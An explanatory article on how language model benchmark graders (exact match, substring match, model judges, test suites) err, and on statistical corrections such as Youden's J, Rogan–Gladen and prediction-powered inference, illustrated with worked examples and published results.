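# Grading metrics and grader validation in language model evaluation

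## What a grader does and how it can be wrong

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. Developers run a model on the set and report the share it got right. That share is used to rank models, track progress from year to year and inform decisions about release. A grader is the string rule, program, second language model or person that assigns a grade to each answer. It applies a grading criterion, the condition an answer must meet to count as correct. On most benchmarks, the criterion refers to a reference answer, which is the answer (or list of answers) that the benchmark's makers recorded as correct.

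Graders make mistakes, and these affect the score along with the model's own mistakes. A model can lose a point for writing a correct formula in an unexpected form, or gain one for mentioning the right name before giving the wrong one as its answer.

### From response to score

The model produces a response, which may be one word or several pages of reasoning. A program or a judge extracts the part that counts as the answer. The grader compares that part with the reference answer, or with a list of requirements (a rubric), and assigns a grade. The grade is usually 1 or 0, but some systems give partial credit. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a service, which the company is now retiring, that allows any value in between. The score is the average of the grades.

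A grader can extract the wrong answer from a response before it compares anything with the reference. *vSkipper* (2026) describes an altered model that answered a school arithmetic problem with 594, placed the number after the expected marker, and then added a line stating 95% confidence. The extraction rule took the last number in the response, so the grader compared 95 with the reference. A stricter rule that requires a number directly after the marker handles this case but finds nothing when the model puts a dollar sign there. Switching between the two rules changed the measured difference between the altered model and the original by 11 percentage points.

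Evaluation designers must decide how to score a response when the grader can't extract an answer from it. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) separates wrong answers from responses with no readable answer and from runs that crashed or timed out, but counts all of them as incorrect, so the accuracy figure mixes mathematical mistakes with formatting ones. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives zero to a response that lacks the required format, according to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*. But if a model judge returns no readable verdict, Inspect leaves the answer unscored and excludes it from the average, according to UK AISI's *Model Grading*. If this happened mostly on questions the model got wrong, the score would rise even if the judge never accepted a wrong answer.

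### The main grading criteria

*Exact match* accepts an answer only if, after light clean-up, it is the same string as a reference answer. The clean-up in *BOS Summary* (2026) is typical: it lowercases the text, drops punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, paired exact match with a softer measure, *word-overlap F1*. Let P be the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. Then

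F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is 1 for identical word sets and 0 when no word is shared. Even people do poorly on exact match. When the *SQuAD* team graded one annotator's answers against the others', exact match gave 77.0% and F1 gave 86.8%, mostly because one person would write "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

*Substring match*, which some papers call containment, accepts any answer that contains the reference. The code in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* converts both texts to lower case and searches for the reference in the output. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives both strict and loose (substring) accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems, and uses the loose one because Google's Gemma 3 models scored low under the strict rule.

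For questions with numerical answers, *last-number extraction* compares the final number in the response with the reference. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) warns that this number may be an intermediate result or unrelated to the answer. *Symbolic equivalence* uses a computer algebra program to test whether two expressions are equal, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. This depends on the program parsing the notation correctly. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the algebra library SymPy failed to match −4in with −4ni because the symbols were in a different order and the imaginary unit was typeset differently.

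*Multiple-choice grading* comes in two forms. In the first, a program searches the response for the chosen letter. The code for MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam benchmark, looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. *ABCD* (2026) notes that when the code's searches fail, it uses the last standalone letter in that range. That letter can be the pronoun "I", so a response ending "I am not sure" can be graded as choosing option I. The second form compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and ignores what it writes. NVIDIA's evaluation toolkit supports this method.

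A *model judge* is a language model used as a grader. With a reference, the judge receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference. This lets it recognise paraphrases that string rules miss. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) applied exact match, a containment rule and a judge to the same task. It described exact match as the strictest and the judge as lenient, with a high rate of wrongly accepted answers. Without a reference, the judge gets only a general question about the response. In one example from UK AISI, the question is whether the response reinforces the user's mistaken belief, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge of what is true. A judge's output is text, so a program has to extract the verdict from it. At default settings, a borderline answer can also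 receive different grades on different runs.

A *rubric* replaces the single reference with a list of requirements, which a person or a model checks one by one. *Running tests* is the usual method for code. The grader executes the model's program and checks whether the tests pass, but the tests can be too strict or too loose. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found both problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Some tests rejected working code because they enforced details that were not in the prompt, and others passed incomplete work because they covered too little of the requested feature. In *human grading*, people read and judge the responses, with or without a reference. Researchers commonly treat these judgments as the standard for automated methods, though people misread things too.

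### A worked example

Suppose the question is how many legs a spider has, and the reference answer is "8". The table shows six responses and their grades under four criteria. The second column shows the correct grade. A response should pass only if it settles on one answer and that answer is right.

| Response | Correct? | Exact match | Substring match | Last number | Committed final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
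| 8 | yes | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Eight | yes | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| It has 8 legs | yes | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| Either 6 or 8 | no | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| Not 8 but 6 | no | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| 18 | no | reject | accept | reject | reject |

A *false acceptance* is a wrong answer that the grader marks correct, and a *false rejection* is a correct answer that it marks wrong. Substring match produces three false acceptances here, because "18" contains the character 8 and the search ignores "either" and "not". Exact match produces no false acceptances but two false rejections. The problem with "Eight" also occurred in *Quasar* (2017), a question-answering dataset, where human testers lost credit for typing "0" when the reference had "zero".

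*Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. *Youden's J* combines them:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

| | Exact match | Substring match | Last number | Committed final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 1/6 | 5/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| False acceptances | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| False rejections | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
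| Sensitivity | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Specificity | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Youden's J | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The true score for the six responses is 3/6, but exact match gives 1/6 and substring match gives 5/6. Last-number extraction gives the correct 3/6 only because its one false acceptance cancels its one false rejection. A plausible average is therefore weak evidence that the individual grades are right. Word-overlap F1 also fails to tell answers apart, giving "It has 8 legs", "Either 6 or 8" and "Not 8 but 6" the same 0.4 because each has four words and shares one of them with the reference.

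These six responses are meant to break the rules, so the negative J for substring match is little evidence of how it performs on ordinary answers. The perfect column matches the correct grades because both apply the same standard. A real program or judge first has to find the answer a response commits to, and can fail at that.

J runs from −1 to 1. A perfect grader has a J of 1, a grader that guesses has 0, and a grader that does worse than chance has a negative value. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer J to plain accuracy because it does not depend on how common each kind of answer is. In one of their cases, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which are violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and correctly clears 85% of the other responses; Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 90% against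 85%, because most responses are harmless, but Judge A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49. When a grader is used to compare two models, the difference it measures is the true difference multiplied by J. J weighs both kinds of error equally, so anyone more concerned about false acceptances than false rejections still needs to see sensitivity and specificity separately.

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two graders after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

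κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of answers on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out its own proportion of passes at random. In the spider example, where half the responses are correct, kappa against the true grades equals J in every column. The two part ways when one kind of answer is rare. Take a grader with sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so that J is 0.8. If only 5% of the answers are correct, its kappa falls to about 0.43. Collot and colleagues object to kappa on this ground, and also because it measures consistency between two sources of labels when the thing wanted is accuracy against the truth. The second objection assumes that somebody has the truth. For two human graders who disagree, with nobody to settle the matter, kappa remains a reasonable thing to report.

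### What a committed final answer requires

Evaluators sometimes ask for a "correct, confident final answer". Here "confident" means committing to an answer and has little to do with tone. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) contains an early version of this idea. The paper introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. Its model judge marks a response correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play in a World Cup match. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, and "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, although a substring search would pass both. A third grade, "not attempted", covers responses such as "I don't know".

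That left it unclear how to grade some hedged answers, meaning responses that offer several candidates without choosing. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, had the original judge grade each response ten times and read the responses with the least consistent grades. Hedges and soft refusals were among the recurring causes. Their revised instructions let a response hedge and list candidates as long as it eventually commits to one, and only that one is graded. This prevents a model from earning credit by listing guesses. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, a response that gives Malia and Sasha but adds that it would have to double-check is graded correct. A response that offers three different pairs joined by "or" is graded as not attempted, even though one of the pairs is right.

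Under this scheme, "Either 6 or 8" earns no credit but isn't marked wrong, which can affect the final score. SimpleQA Verified's headline score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same, at 28.3 and 28.2. Claude Opus 4 answered only 19.2% of all questions correctly, against 27.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it left nearly two thirds unattempted and was right on more than half of those it attempted.

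### Grader errors and reference errors

A *reference error* occurs when the recorded answer is wrong or incomplete. If the answer key for the spider question listed "6", exact match would reject "8" even though the comparison worked correctly. A *grader error* is a wrong grade given when the question and the reference are both sound. Questions can also be defective, either because they are ambiguous or because they omit something needed to answer them.

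Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists sort apparent model failures along these lines. One grader error came from a problem about a rope around three balls. The model gave the tension as P/(3√6) and the reference was √6P/18. These are equal, but the benchmark gave no credit because it scores by the edits needed to turn one expression into the other. Another problem asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without stating the energy formula, and two common conventions give results that differ by a factor of four. The physicists called this a benchmark error, their term for faults in either the question or the reference. They checked for these faults first, so a case with a bad question and a bad grader counts only as a benchmark error.

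Wei and colleagues did a similar breakdown for SimpleQA. A third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the judge marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and attributed 15 to mistakes by the judge and 13 to mistakes by the person, who had answered incompletely or contradicted their own source. The other 28 came from faults in the questions or reference answers, so the researchers estimated that about 3% of the benchmark is defective. They read only rejected answers, so they could not find any that the judge had wrongly accepted, and their estimate assumes there were none.

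These errors need different remedies. A more capable judge will recognise √6P/18 in another form, but if it sees only a faulty reference, it tends to repeat the error. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that reference-based labels marked incorrect but human annotators found factually correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced reference errors from older benchmarks into newer ones that had reused their labels, sometimes across many generated variants of one question.

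Faulty references can wrongly raise a model's score as well as lower it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests in which models operate software tools, describes a task that called for a return action the rubric did not explicitly require. The database remained unchanged, but the benchmark recorded a pass.

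## How grader errors change a measured score

### The score equation

Let θ be a model's true accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that are really correct, and let p be the share that the grader accepts. The accepted answers come from two groups. Correct answers contribute sensitivity × θ. Wrong answers contribute (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ), where 1 − specificity is the false acceptance rate. Adding the two and collecting the terms in θ gives

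p = J × θ + (1 − specificity),

where J is Youden's J. This is the score to expect on average; a finite set of questions adds sampling noise. The spider example fits it. Substring match had a J of −1/3 and a specificity of 0, and half the responses were correct, so the equation gives −1/6 + 1 = 5/6.

A model that gets every answer wrong still scores 1 − specificity, and a perfect model scores only the sensitivity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 as its running example. With this judge, a model with true accuracy θ gets a score of p = 0.6θ + 0.3, which equals its true accuracy only at 75%. Scores are too high below that point (a model with 20% accuracy scores 42%) and too low above it (one with 95% accuracy scores 87%).

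When a grader has the same error rates for two models, the false acceptance term cancels when their scores are subtracted, so the measured difference is J times the true one. If J is positive, the better model still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. The models with true scores of 20% and 95% are 75 points apart, but their measured scores are 45 points apart.

### When the error rates differ between models

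Suppose an update lowers a model's true accuracy from 80% to 60%, while the grader's sensitivity stays at 0.98. The table shows the measured score if the grader's false acceptance rate stays at 10% and if it rises to 50%.

| | True accuracy | False acceptance | Points from correct answers | Points from wrong answers | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 10% | 78.4 | 2.0 | 80.4% |
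| Weaker model, same error rates | 60% | 10% | 58.8 | 4.0 | 62.8% |
| Weaker model, more hedging | 60% | 50% | 58.8 | 20.0 | 78.8% |

With constant error rates, the measured score falls by 17.6 points, which is J (0.88) times the 20-point fall in true accuracy. But the false acceptance rate can rise without any change to the grader. If the weaker model is less sure of its answers and lists several candidates, a substring search will find the reference among them more often. If this raises the false acceptance rate to 50%, the score falls by only 1.6 points. On 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs at these scores is about 1.8 points, so most evaluators would report no change. At a false acceptance rate of 54% the fall disappears, and at 60% the weaker model appears to have improved, with a score of 82.8%.

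Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives the general form for an old and a new version of a model:

measured change = J(old) × true change + shift,

shift = (change in sensitivity) × θ(new) + (change in false acceptance) × (1 − θ(new)).

In the example, the shift is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 points, which offsets most of the 17.6-point fall. The measured change has the wrong sign whenever the shift is larger than J(old) × true change and in the opposite direction. This error is therefore most likely when the two versions have similar accuracy. If a new version improves from 80% to 82%, the gain measured with this grader is 1.76 points. A 10-point drop in false acceptance on the 18% of answers that are incorrect would lower the score by 1.8 points, which is more than the gain.

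This problem is hard to detect from the grader's overall accuracy alone. In the example, someone who checked equal numbers of answers from both models would find that the grader was right on 87.6% of them. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on six models. Each model answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, under six prompt conditions, and an automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims. Measured against labels from another language model, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916 over 288 responses, but it wrongly flagged 2.6% of the acceptable responses under one prompt and 33.3% under another.

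With only 48 responses per prompt, Crayton could not rule out that the scorer's error rates were equal. A larger check on 300 matched cases was more informative. By the automatic scorer's labels, a follow-up prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. By the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

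### Correcting a score with measured error rates

Solving the score equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

estimated θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J.

For the original model, this is (0.804 − 0.1) / 0.88 = 80%. The hedging model has its own false acceptance rate of 50%, so J is 0.48 and the result is (0.788 − 0.5) / 0.48 = 60%. Both results are exactly right because the error rates in the example are known. In practice, an evaluator estimates these rates from a calibration set, a set of answers that each have a trusted grade and a grade from the grader under test.

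Those estimates add uncertainty. Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from the approximate variance

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²,

where n is the number of test answers that only the judge has graded, m₀ the number of wrong answers in the calibration set, and m₁ the number of correct ones. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side of the estimate. (Their full version adds a few artificial observations to each count so that the interval behaves better in small samples.) Judge verdicts are cheap, so an evaluator can make n very large and remove the first term. The other two shrink only with more trusted labels. Dividing by J² makes weak judges expensive: halving J doubles the width of the interval, other things equal.

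Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each of 21 levels of true accuracy, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels. The 95% intervals around the raw judge score almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the point where the errors cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The paper gives about 200 calibration labels as enough for an interval narrower than 10 points when the judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 and the raw score is 30%. This is an easy case because that judge would give a raw score of 30% to a model with no correct answers, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval extends only upward from zero. For a model with a true accuracy of 60%, the same variance formula gives a width of about 17 points with 200 labels, and narrowing the interval to 10 points takes about 560 labels.

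The mix of correct and wrong answers in the labeled set also matters. The paper's allocation rule uses a ratio of wrong to correct answers of roughly (1/p − 1) times the square root of (1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity), where p is the raw score. With the same judge and a raw score of 30%, that means about four wrong answers for each correct one. Evaluators don't know the error rates beforehand, so the method starts with a pilot of around ten answers of each kind to estimate them.

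In the worked example, 100 correct and 100 wrong labelled answers from each model would be enough to detect the fall. With an unlimited test set, the formula gives 80% ± 2.8 points for the original model and 60% ± 8.9 points for the weaker one. The weaker model's interval is wider because the grader is much less accurate on its answers.

But if people can label 200 of the weaker model's answers, they could instead label 200 chosen at random and average those labels, without using the automated grader. That gives 60% ± 6.8, a narrower interval than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human labels alone. If the judge has equal sensitivity and specificity and there are unlimited test answers, both rates must exceed about 85% before the correction can do better. At 90%, it does better for true accuracies between about 17% and 83%.

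They then tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. None of the seven was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, even the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so.

The correction also returns an impossible negative accuracy when the raw score is below the measured false acceptance rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct a classifier's count of similar pairs among 65,704. It set the estimate to zero whenever the classifier marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a more serious case from a company's transaction agents, in which an automated check found no defects in a batch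 where human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula cannot produce a positive estimate from a raw rate of zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach corrects the average directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. An evaluator takes the judge's average on the large test set and subtracts the amount by which the judge over-scored the labelled answers:

estimated θ = judge's average on the test set − average of (judge's grade − true grade) on the calibration set.

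This is *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI. For the hedging model, the judge's average is 78.8% and it over-scores labelled answers by 18.8 points, which gives 60%. A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the judge gets:

estimated θ = true average on the calibration set + λ × (judge's average on the test set − judge's average on the calibration set).

The estimate is the human-labelled average alone when λ is 0, and the ordinary PPI estimate when λ is 1. PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. This λ is close to 0 for a useless judge, so a bad judge does little harm beyond the cost of running it. The Rogan–Gladen correction has no such safeguard, because it always divides by J.

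In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods assuming that the labelled answers are a random sample of all the answers. They proved that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. For right-or-wrong grades, a well-tuned PPI++ reaches the lowest variance that any standard estimator can have in large samples. Rogan–Gladen has a larger variance partly because it uses the labelled answers only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards the share that are correct, which is itself evidence about the model's accuracy when the sample is random.

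In Chen and colleagues' simulations with 2,000 answers, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6. They also compared the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, pairing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models and labelling a random 10% of the 414 to 494 votes per pair. The table gives the average width of the 90% intervals over 1,000 random splits.

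| Method | Average interval width, in points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |
| PPI | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval 76 points wide gives almost no information about who won. The judges here were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and each calibration set had fewer than 50 votes. Because the method divides by J, these conditions are close to its worst case.

Rogan–Gladen does have an advantage when the calibration set is not a random sample. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set with 50% correct answers and calibration sets with between 25% and 75%, keeping the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased and PPI did not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed the first result even though it proposes a rival method. The average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.7 points, while the rival was off by 14 points in either direction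 when the calibration set had 30% or 70% correct answers. (The rival needed fewer labels when the two sets matched.)

PPI++ is therefore the better choice when the labels cover a random sample of the model's own answers, because it makes better use of them. Rogan–Gladen suits a labeled set with a deliberately chosen mix of right and wrong answers, such as one built with the allocation rule above.

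### One model's error rates applied to another

Labels are expensive, and a team that has already measured its grader on last year's model will want to reuse the result. In the worked example, this means correcting the weaker model's score of 78.8% with the original false acceptance rate of 10%:

(0.788 − 0.1) / 0.88 = 78.2%.

The true figure is 60%. The correction barely helps because its error rates come from the original model, which rarely hedged. PPI with the old labels does no better. It gives an estimate of 78.4%, because the judge over-scored the original model by only 0.4 points. Li shows that the error from reusing old rates always equals the shift divided by the old J, which here is 16 / 0.88, or 18.2 points.

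*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the use of one set of grader error rates to correct two models' scores. The false acceptance terms cancel, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, the grader's true acceptance rate minus its false acceptance rate. As long as J is positive, the correction cannot change which model is ahead, and if the raw scores put the wrong model first, the correction increases that model's lead.

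Fiedler first simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity. One set of runs fixed the difference in J between the models at 0.05 and varied J. Even at moderate values of J, intervals from the shared correction contained the true gap too rarely, and at low values they contained it even less often. Another set fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. By the time the difference reached 0.3, the shared correction had a larger bias and worse coverage than the uncorrected scores. Rogan–Gladen with separate labels for each model removed much of the bias, but its intervals were wide. PPI++, also with separate labels, stayed close to its intended coverage throughout.

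The test on real data used 1,290 mathematics questions and 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered them. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing the answer key or the final letter. Fiedler took the true grades from the answer key and used a random third of the questions as the calibration set. Both judges were noticeably better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's, especially in biology.

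| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |

The next table compares estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The shared correction applies the grader's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models. The separate correction uses the grader's error rates on each model's own answers, which requires twice as many labels. PPI++ also uses labels from both models, but needs only as many in total as the shared correction.

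| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw scores | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
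| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better than Qwen. With Mistral Large as judge, the raw scores put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The main cause was a difference in sensitivity, as the judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's.

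Separate calibration did not fix the biology results either. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were still about 100 points wide or more. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated the lead, and doubling its labels produced narrower intervals that excluded the true value under both judges. With Mistral Large as the judge, even Qwen's own error rates gave an estimated accuracy of 57.7% for Qwen, against a true 71.8%. The rates measured on a third of the questions evidently did not match the rest well, and a J of 0.38 magnified the mismatch. Grading was also hard because the judges did not have the answer key. A judge with a reference answer would probably have a higher J.

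In the mathematics results, the models were practically tied, yet both the raw scores and the shared correction showed Qwen ahead with high confidence. Sharing error rates might have looked safe here, because the judges' J values were moderate and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Fiedler therefore treats similar J values as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

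On engineering questions from the same benchmark, Mistral Large's specificity as a grader was 16 points lower on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's, while its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. These differences partly cancel in J, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately before using the same values for different models.

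A comparison can also be accurate by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw scores were 72.3% for Gemma 3 and 69.8% for the other model, while their true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. The judge over-scored both models by about 39 points, so Gemma 3's measured lead of 2.5 points was almost the same as its true lead of 2.6.

### When error rates can be reused

Teams collect human labels in advance, while test answers arrive in batches with different shares of correct answers. Lee and colleagues argue that the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse the same labels for every new batch if the judge's chance of accepting an answer depends only on whether the answer is correct. They consider this assumption reasonable when the judge and its prompt stay the same.

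The mathematics is sound, and Fiedler disputes only how often the condition holds when the batches come from different models. Lee and colleagues' evidence doesn't settle this, because their simulations keep the error rates fixed and their Chatbot Arena test draws the calibration and test answers at random from the same pool. In an appendix they acknowledge that response length, style or prompt type could break the condition. They suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses.

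Li tested the reuse of error rates on coding agents, where running the benchmark's tests provides the true grade. The study used three judges and 20 pairs of successive agent versions on 250 software issues. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version was worse than leaving it uncorrected in 59 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair. The average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of this increase was ordinary noise, which the correction amplifies when it divides by a low J. Median J values were only 0.19 to 0.38. In simulations where the judge had the same error rates on all agents, reuse still multiplied the error by about 1.7. The real increase was about fivefold, more than in any of the 200 simulations.

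Unlike in the worked example, the errors here favoured the stronger agents. Li's judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from stronger agents, presumably because those patches looked more convincing. After adjusting for the task, the correlation between an agent's success rate and its false acceptance rate averaged 0.82. Grader errors therefore don't always favour the weaker model, as they can when it hedges and is graded by a substring search. Under a model judge, they can favour a stronger model because its output is more polished.

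Sometimes a judge misgrades one model more than another because of a habit unrelated to success. In a customer-service test in Li's study, the agents' instructions told them not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The benchmark's own grading, which ignored the rule, put GPT-4o 9 points behind Claude on retail tasks, but GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, put it 17.8 points ahead. Nearly a third of the judge's explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited the rule. Checking the judge against labels from GPT-4o's conversations alone could not have revealed how it would treat Claude's.

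Given these results, calibrating the grader separately for each model is the safer default, as is calibrating it for each prompt condition when comparing prompts. Reusing a calibration is easier to defend for further batches from the same model under the same prompt. Reusing it across models requires checking that the error rates match. That check needs labeled outputs from each model, so much of the labeling effort saved by reuse is lost.

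Li instead recommends a paired audit, which means drawing tasks at random, finding the true grade of both versions on each, and estimating the difference with PPI++. This is valid no matter how the judge's errors vary between versions, but the judge saves few labels. With 80 tasks, using the judge narrowed the average interval from 14.9 points to 14.2. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the minority where they differ helps measure the difference, and the judges were not very good at grading those tasks.

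### Where the error rates come from

None of these formulas can supply the grader's error rates. With a sensitivity of 0.98, a measured score of 78.8% is consistent with a true accuracy of 80.4% if the grader never accepts a wrong answer, 60% if it accepts half of them, and 31% if it accepts 70% of them. A larger test set would make the measured score more precise but would not help determine which of these accuracies is correct.

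Finding the right row requires answers whose correct grade is known because people or tests have checked them or because someone planted them. The number needed depends on the size of the change to be detected. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between error rates of around 20% to 30% requires about 292 relevant cases per condition. For false acceptance, the relevant cases are wrong answers. A model with 80% accuracy gives about 292 wrong answers out of 1,460, and someone has to check all 1,460 to find them.

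The rise from 10% to 50% in the worked example is much easier to detect. A standard sample-size calculation gives about 20 wrong answers per model, which requires checking about 100 answers from the original model and 50 from the weaker one, including both accepted and rejected answers.

The trusted grades can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth, and Crayton's reference labels came from a language model, so those error rates measure disagreement with another judge. If the trusted source and the grader make the same mistake, such as accepting a fluent wrong answer, the grade counts as correct in the calibration set and the correction doesn't remove the error from the score.

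## The same answers graded under different criteria

Researchers can measure how much a score depends on the grader by saving a model's answers and grading them several times under different criteria. The questions and responses stay the same, so any change in the score comes from grading. In the score equation, true accuracy is fixed and only sensitivity and specificity vary. The method saves compute because the model runs only once, but it shows only that the grades differ. Researchers still need trusted labels to find out which grader is right.

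### Exact match and substring match on short answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, made an early comparison of this kind. They had Llama 2 13B Chat answer exam questions in five subjects without seeing the multiple-choice options, and then graded the answers by hand. Accuracy under substring match differed from accuracy under human grading by 16.8 points on average, and by more than 12 points in every subject. The average difference was 8.7 points with GPT-3.5 as judge and 4.5 points with GPT-4. In philosophy, however, GPT-4 was off by 14.5 points and GPT-3.5 by 2.3.

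Kapoor and colleagues describe two opposite faults in substring match. It rejects "NYC" when the reference is "New York City", and it accepts a rambling response that contains the right string among several wrong answers. Their figures are absolute differences in accuracy, so they do not show which fault was more common.

A pilot in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* counted the two kinds of error separately. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed version of Qwen3-8B, answered trivia and general-knowledge questions from three public datasets. Two people labelled 180 of the answers, and a third resolved their disagreements. Excluding refusals and two undecidable cases, 115 answers were correct and 26 were wrong, a true accuracy of 81.6%.

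| | Exact match | Substring match |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections, of 115 correct answers | 48 | 19 |
| False acceptances, of 26 wrong answers | 0 | 2 |
| Reported score | 47.5% | 69.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.58 | 0.76 |

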